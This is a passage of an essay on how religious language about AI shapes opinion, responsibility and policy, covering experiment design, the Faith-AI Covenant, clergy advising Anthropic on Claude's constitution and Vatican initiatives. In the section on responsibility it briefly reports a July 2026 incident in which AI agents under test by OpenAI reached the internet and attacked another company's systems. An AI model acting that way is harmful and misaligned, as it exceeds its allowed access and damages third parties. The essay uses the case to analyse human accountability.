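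Researchers could measure *agreement* as the change in support for inspections compared with the weather-report group, and *polarisation* as the difference in that change between believers and non-believers, or between parties. *Attention* needs a separate test, because participants in an experiment have to read whatever they receive. Researchers could show each person a list of headlines, including one for the AI message, and record which article the person opens. A week later, they could ask participants what they remember.

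Two more questions would address complaints specifically about apocalyptic language. Asking participants whether an opponent of inspections might be honest and well informed would test Cathleen Kaveny's worry that prophetic accusation makes people see opponents as enemies. Asking whether they would accept a weaker version of the law would test Jürgen Habermas's claim that religious conflicts resist compromise.

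Researchers could adapt the procedure in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) to study religious language. Participants answered questions about AI and wrote a description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after reading material written with or without language that makes AI sound human. If the material used religious language instead, the descriptions would show whether readers start describing AI as a god or a demon themselves, which a question about policy would not reveal.

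The experiment would have to be large. For a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *s*² / *d*²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference to detect. On the question that Li and colleagues asked about how serious climate change is, *s* was about 34 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Detecting a difference of 3 points would therefore take about 2,000 people in each group, and detecting the one-point average that Sarkar and Coppock found would take about 18,500.

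Asking people's views beforehand would roughly halve these numbers if opinions about AI are as stable as those on climate change, though they may well be less stable. But testing whether the effect is 3 points larger for believers than for non-believers takes four times as many people as detecting a 3-point effect overall. With equal numbers of believers and non-believers, that comes to about 4,200 people in each group of the experiment, or 21,000 in all, about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi had.

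Even then, the experiment would measure only the effect of reading one short text once. To learn what repeated preaching does, researchers would have to work with congregations, some of which would hear a series of sermons on AI a year before the others did. Bryan, Choi and Karlan have already randomised who received six months of evangelical teaching, so a trial on that scale is feasible. Pastors would have to agree to have the timing of their AI sermons chosen at random, and the researchers would have to make sure that the sermons did not try to change anyone's faith.

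## Who is made responsible, and what has changed in companies and governments

A speaker can tell listeners whom to blame when something goes wrong with AI without changing their opinions of the technology. Critics worry that religious speakers shift blame from the people who build and sell AI to fate, sin, "humanity" or the machine. Believers can reply that their traditions have always included many teachings on personal guilt and duty.

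In 2007 the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined a person as accountable if he has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question and judge him, and if he may then face consequences. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal meets every part of this definition. Tax officials, relying partly on software that scored families for risk, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public and published its findings in December 2020. The cabinet resigned the next month, and its members could not excuse themselves by blaming the software.

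### How each framing assigns blame and duty

| Framing | Who acts | Who answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel (Leo XIV) | A few powerful companies and the people who work for them | The same people, to everyone their systems affect and to God | End monopolies, open AI to debate, divide the work |
| Antichrist (Peter Thiel) | Campaigners and officials who want worldwide limits | The same campaigners, though nothing could clear them | Refuse a global regulator and keep inventing |
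| Covenant (Benjamin Netanyahu) | "Humanity", led by the main AI nations | Nobody in particular | Act quickly and together |
| Covenant (Josh Hawley) | Companies, and the citizens who must restrain them | Companies to the law, politicians to voters | Laws on work, data centres and children |
| Machine as god or demon (some technologists) | The machine | Nobody, once it exists | Join the race and hope the machine is kind |

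The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems, is a good test case for these framings. On Leo's account, the people who set up and approved the test are responsible, because he holds that AI systems have no conscience and cannot bear responsibility.

Nehemiah supports Leo's point better than Babel does. Genesis 11 doesn't name a single builder, though the Jewish historian Josephus later blamed a ruler, Nimrod. Nehemiah 3 names dozens of people and the stretch of wall each repaired, and verse 5 records that the nobles of Tekoa refused to help. An AI company could keep a similar list of who approved each safety test and who objected. According to El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), Cardinal Michael Czerny, who coordinates the Vatican's work on AI, told a European forum in November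 that Babel and Jerusalem were both collective efforts, so people should ask how the builders worked and what came of it.

Talk of sin can make responsibility vaguer, because a phrase such as "idolatry of profit" does not identify a sinner. Pope John Paul II addressed this in 1984, when many Catholics had begun to speak of sinful social structures. He wrote that such structures result from many personal sins, including those of people who could have prevented an evil but kept quiet from laziness or fear. By that standard, an engineer who noticed that the test agents could reach the internet and didn't mention it would share the blame.

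Thiel is the most willing to name people, but he accuses them of helping to cause a tyranny that doesn't exist. His argument directs attention away from OpenAI and towards anyone who cites the attack as a reason for worldwide limits. Someone who thinks prophecy has already settled the future might go further and say that nobody is to blame. But Jesus rejects that excuse in Matthew 18:7, where he says that causes of sin are bound to come, but "woe to" the person through whom they come.

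Whom the covenant framing holds responsible depends almost entirely on the covenant's terms. If "humanity" failed at Hugging Face, OpenAI's share of the guilt is negligible. Hawley's version would give a court a defendant, but his published terms cover jobs, electricity and children, not an AI agent that attacks another company.

People who describe AI as a demon or a god can blame either the machine or the humans behind it. In Elon Musk's demon metaphor, the blame fell on the man with the pentagram who summons it, until Musk decided that no individual could halt the race. Robert Geraci, the religion scholar who compared such talk with ancient apocalyptic writing, now stresses money. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse*, he says Sam Altman has "a financial incentive" to say that human-level AI is close. Altman is also helping to build it, so his forecasts are partly statements of intent,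 and his listeners can ask him to justify them.

Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that Czerny also found company leaders' warnings unusual. He could hardly think of another case in which the people most deeply involved were among the first to sound the alarm, except perhaps some nuclear physicists. He concluded that governments need to set stricter rules. Warning of the danger does not relieve company leaders of their own duty, or explain why they went ahead.

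Secular speakers avoid blame just as easily. An executive who says that competition with China leaves him no choice is also presenting his decision as outside his control. Religious language therefore makes responsibility clearer only when the speaker says who must do what, and who can hold them to it.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

One group has tried to turn the word "covenant" into an agreement with AI companies. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organised the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant in New York on 30 April 2026, where representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the alliance dates from 2018 and works with clergy on extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Its main partner is Joanna Shields, a British baroness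 and former executive at Google and Facebook who now runs Precognition, a firm that advises governments and companies on AI.

IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists a wide range of religious participants, including Catholic, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives, New York rabbis, Sikhs, Hindus, Baha'is, the mosque Masjid Muhammad and a Won Buddhist temple. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, also took part.

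Shields wants the meetings to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Canadian channel CP24. The covenant will have no legal force. A steering group is supposed to draw up a plan for it after a final summit in Abu Dhabi, then monitor some of the results.

The organisers originally planned meetings in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore in 2026, before the summit. Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative* announced the Paris session for 26 June. African church leaders, Muslim leaders and technologists met in Nairobi on 13 October and discussed child protection, radicalisation and the place of African languages and values in AI systems, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi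 roundtable* (2026). The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan announced the Singapore session for 4 December and called it the fourth, so the Beijing and Bengaluru meetings had apparently not happened by then.

Al Bayan still described the ethical framework as something the initiative would help to draft. After seven months, the organisers do not appear to have published any principles. Agreement among so many faiths is difficult, and Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in New York, told the Associated Press that religious communities "see priorities differently". But other groups have agreed on principles, in the Rome Call and in a multifaith Joint Statement on AI Ethics from the autumn of 2025. The Joint Statement, which the National Association of Evangelicals supports, has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good.

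The organisers have therefore delivered less than the name "covenant" implies. In Deuteronomy the parties know the terms, and chapter 31 requires priests to read the law aloud every seven years to men, women, children and resident foreigners. The New York participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The rule probably made the talk franker, since engineers could admit doubts their employers would not want published. It also means that nobody outside can hold a company to any promise it made in the room. On Bovens's definition, the companies are not yet accountable to anyone through the covenant, because there is no agreed conduct for a forum to judge.

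### Religious advisers and Claude's constitution

Anthropic has gone further than other AI companies in consulting clergy about its own product. It trains its chatbot, Claude, with a document it calls a constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. In the original method, described in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and further training rewards answers like the ones it picked.

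The wording of the principles can therefore affect what millions of people read. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to agree to end treatment for her dying father. The revised answers will tend to focus on what he wanted if the principles stress the patient's own choices, and more on what she owes him if they stress family duty. The engineers may have no views on such cases, but many religious traditions have long-established ones.

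Anthropic published the current version of the constitution in January 2026 and thanked outside readers for their comments, including two Catholic clergymen, Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture and education department and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley. In late March, about 15 religious thinkers met with the company to help refine the document, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, took part and thought the company had realized that its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom".

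A meeting in late April brought in Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. Quartz describes a two-day seminar in San Francisco on "Claude's moral formation", whose guests also included Muslim, Confucian, Taoist and African indigenous leaders.

Green understood that Anthropic could not write a rule for every situation, so it wanted to shape something like a character disposed to behave well. Religious teachers have long experience of forming character in people. But a character is harder to audit than a rule. An inspector can test in an afternoon whether a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. Judging whether the model is wise would take thousands of conversations, and the inspectors would have to agree on what wisdom is.

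The phrase "moral formation" could also obscure who is responsible. Teachers form a novice or a child so that he can eventually answer for his own actions. If Leo is right that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, Claude will never be able to do this, and the company that formed it must remain responsible for it.

It is hard to find out what the clergy changed. Green recalled that everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but also "a question of what do we do with this information". Anthropic has not published a list of passages it rewrote because of religious advice. Some believers see little sign of religious influence. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, an *Economist* article reposted by Douglas Jacoby, quotes an interviewee named Kadous, who says that Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent mostly "omit religion". He thinks secular humanism has influenced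 the laboratories far more.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, represented the company at the Vatican on 25 May, when Pope Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* and called for AI to be free of monopolistic control. Anthropic is one of the few companies that control AI. Olah's presence suggests that Anthropic takes the criticism seriously, and it also gave the company some of the occasion's prestige. But Anthropic is still not answerable to Leo, who cannot question its staff or penalize it.

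Leo's concern about a few people choosing the morality applies here too. Because of the consultations, more people advise Anthropic, but the company chooses the advisers and decides what to do with their advice. A religious thinker who objected to a passage could resign or complain in public, but could not force the company to remove it.

### Do these meetings draw attention from regulation?

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI-testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence and served as an American science envoy for AI, told the Associated Press that the talks between companies and clergy were a distraction "at best". At worst, she said, they were "diverting attention from things that really matter". She thinks Silicon Valley once believed it could find universal ethical principles, discovered that it couldn't, and is now trying religion to handle the grey areas.

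Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that if participants in the meetings discuss only how to make AI systems good, they have already accepted that companies will build them. Baker wants people to ask first "whether we want to be building these things at all". The objection applies more to an agenda about Claude's character than to Leo, who asks for a slower pace and sometimes for limits on particular uses.

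Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to look at companies' actions and business incentives than to guess at executives' motives. She also worries that religious language encourages a tribal mentality and gives leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". Some OpenAI staff apparently saw something similar in Ilya Sutskever's chants and his burning of an effigy.

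Participants differ on the companies' motives. Green says that the consultation with Anthropic was sincere as far as he could tell, and that religious thinkers would soon notice if it weren't. He is well placed to judge the mood of the meetings, but a sincere company can still ignore advice when a rival is about to release a better model. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR" in the meetings, but also a moral obligation that companies are recognising late and real questioning by some of their staff.

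Shields answers that regulation "can't keep up" with AI, while religious leaders have experience in looking after people's moral safety. This defence is weaker than Green's because the covenant's organisers have held or scheduled four meetings since April without publishing a text, while a Senate committee has approved Hawley's bill on children and chatbots and the American government has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Shields also lends some support to Chowdhury's objection by presenting voluntary norms as a way to fill a gap that legislators might otherwise fill.

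Slight evidence suggests that meeting with companies has not stopped religious bodies from asking for laws. The National Association of Evangelicals, whose president joined a summit on voluntary principles in Athens, had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that America's Catholic bishops are approaching technology leaders and lawmakers at the same time. The greater danger may be that companies use these meetings to deflect regulation, since an executive facing a hostile senator can mention his talks with bishops and rabbis. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (PBS News, 2026) reports that companies were still seeking religious leaders' advice in late October.

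### The Vatican's commission and its diplomats

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has also set up an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Czerny (2026), in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, records that Leo approved it on 3 May, shortly before he signed the encyclical. Four dicasteries (Vatican departments) and three papal academies send representatives, and Leo's document makes Czerny's department the coordinator for a renewable one-year term.

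Formally, the commission's coordinator helps its members cooperate and share information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. Fortune (2026) quotes Czerny describing a larger purpose, which is to help the Vatican address AI for "the whole Church, and the whole world". The commission has no authority over companies or other governments.

The members of the Vatican's AI commission first met on 17 June. They agreed to coordinate work within the Holy See and to support other people's initiatives, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*. In December Czerny said that they were "just getting started". InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reports that they meet about once a month and plan a website. They also hope to propose guidelines on the use of AI for the Vatican, dioceses and parishes.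 These might address whether priests may write sermons with a chatbot, but they would not bind AI laboratories.

As a UN scientific panel on AI prepared to report in June, a Holy See diplomat asked for "rigorous assessment" of the technology (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*). The next month another asked for "robust governance" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*). The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* links this emphasis on cooperation between states to the encyclical. The Holy See is a permanent observer at the UN, so it can speak in the General Assembly but cannot vote there.

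The Vatican's allies are building other platforms. In September the Italian office of the UN-mandated University for Peace held a symposium in Rome with the Pontifical Academy for Life and a papal university. The event was due to end by founding a permanent body, the AI4Peace International Association, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week*. In July a conference of Nobel laureates, religious leaders and others adopted a joint declaration that AI should rest on human dignity, according to Dumont (2026), *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*. The G20 Interfaith Forum has drafted recommendations for governments, and its paper, Richardson (2026), *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, treats legislation and lawsuits as existing good practice. Lopez Conte (2026), *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics*, describes an interfaith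 dialogue for the UN's disarmament research institute and looks for common ground among the religions that could help negotiators.

All this activity is evidence of attention, as is the interest of Washington's think tanks. Brookings published *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* by Turner Lee, Tabassi and Wirtschafter (2026), which discusses the encyclical's implications, and the Council on Foreign Relations included a nuclear security specialist on its panel for *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* (2026). Legislators may notice these discussions, but a discussion is several steps away from a law.

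### Citation and influence

A religious statement influences a law only if the law would have been different without it. A citation doesn't prove influence, because people can cite scripture to justify a decision they have already made. A senator who has spent years listening to sermons may also be influenced by them without ever quoting one.

Leo's encyclical asks legislators to set age limits that protect children online and to hold the platforms accountable, but it cannot have inspired two measures that came before it. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, five months before the encyclical appeared, and Hawley introduced his bill on AI companions in October 2025. The encyclical may still help such laws spread.

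A company's agreement with a religious leader doesn't prove that he influenced it either. Early in 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon because the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Its position on weapons resembles that of Pope Francis, who told the G7 in 2024 that no machine should choose to kill a human being. But Anthropic could have reached that position through worries about unreliable software, and secular campaigners had wanted the same limit for more than a decade.

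The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the hardest case to judge. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and the Holy See negotiated it alongside the member states, the United States, Japan and others. One article requires governments to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The Holy See certainly argued for dignity, but the idea was already well established in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German constitution. The treaty does not refer to any religious statement, and the other negotiators would probably have included dignity anyway.

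The one plain exception is Vatican City State, the pope's own territory, which is legally separate from the Holy See. Its decree on AI took effect on 1 January 2025 and forbids uses that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church, as well as discriminatory and manipulative uses. The decree binds people who work in the state, which covers less than half a square kilometre.

Elsewhere, no binding rule on AI seems traceable to a religious statement, whether papal, evangelical or interfaith. The closest case is the American Senate's removal of the ban on state AI regulation, for which the churches deserve only part of the credit. The Rome Call is voluntary for companies. Leo published his encyclical only in May 2026, and treaties and statutes usually take years, so the absence of a law by December is weak evidence about its eventual effect.

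The Jubilee 2000 campaign better shows what such an effect would look like. Its organisers took their name from Leviticus 25, which tells the Israelites to free slaves and return family land every fiftieth year. They asked rich countries to cancel the unpayable debts of poor ones by 2000. The G7 agreed to much larger debt relief at Cologne in June 1999, and Congress approved money for it the following year. Spencer Bachus, a conservative Republican from Alabama who helped pass the measure in the House, said his faith had moved him. The campaign was not the only cause, since finance ministers had their own reasons for writing off loans that nobody could repay. But its request was specific, with a deadline, a sum of money and a short list of governments that could agree to it. Leo's request for age limits is nearly as specific, because a parliament either passes such a law or doesn't. His call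 to "disarm" AI will need to be made similarly specific before anyone can tell whether a government has complied.
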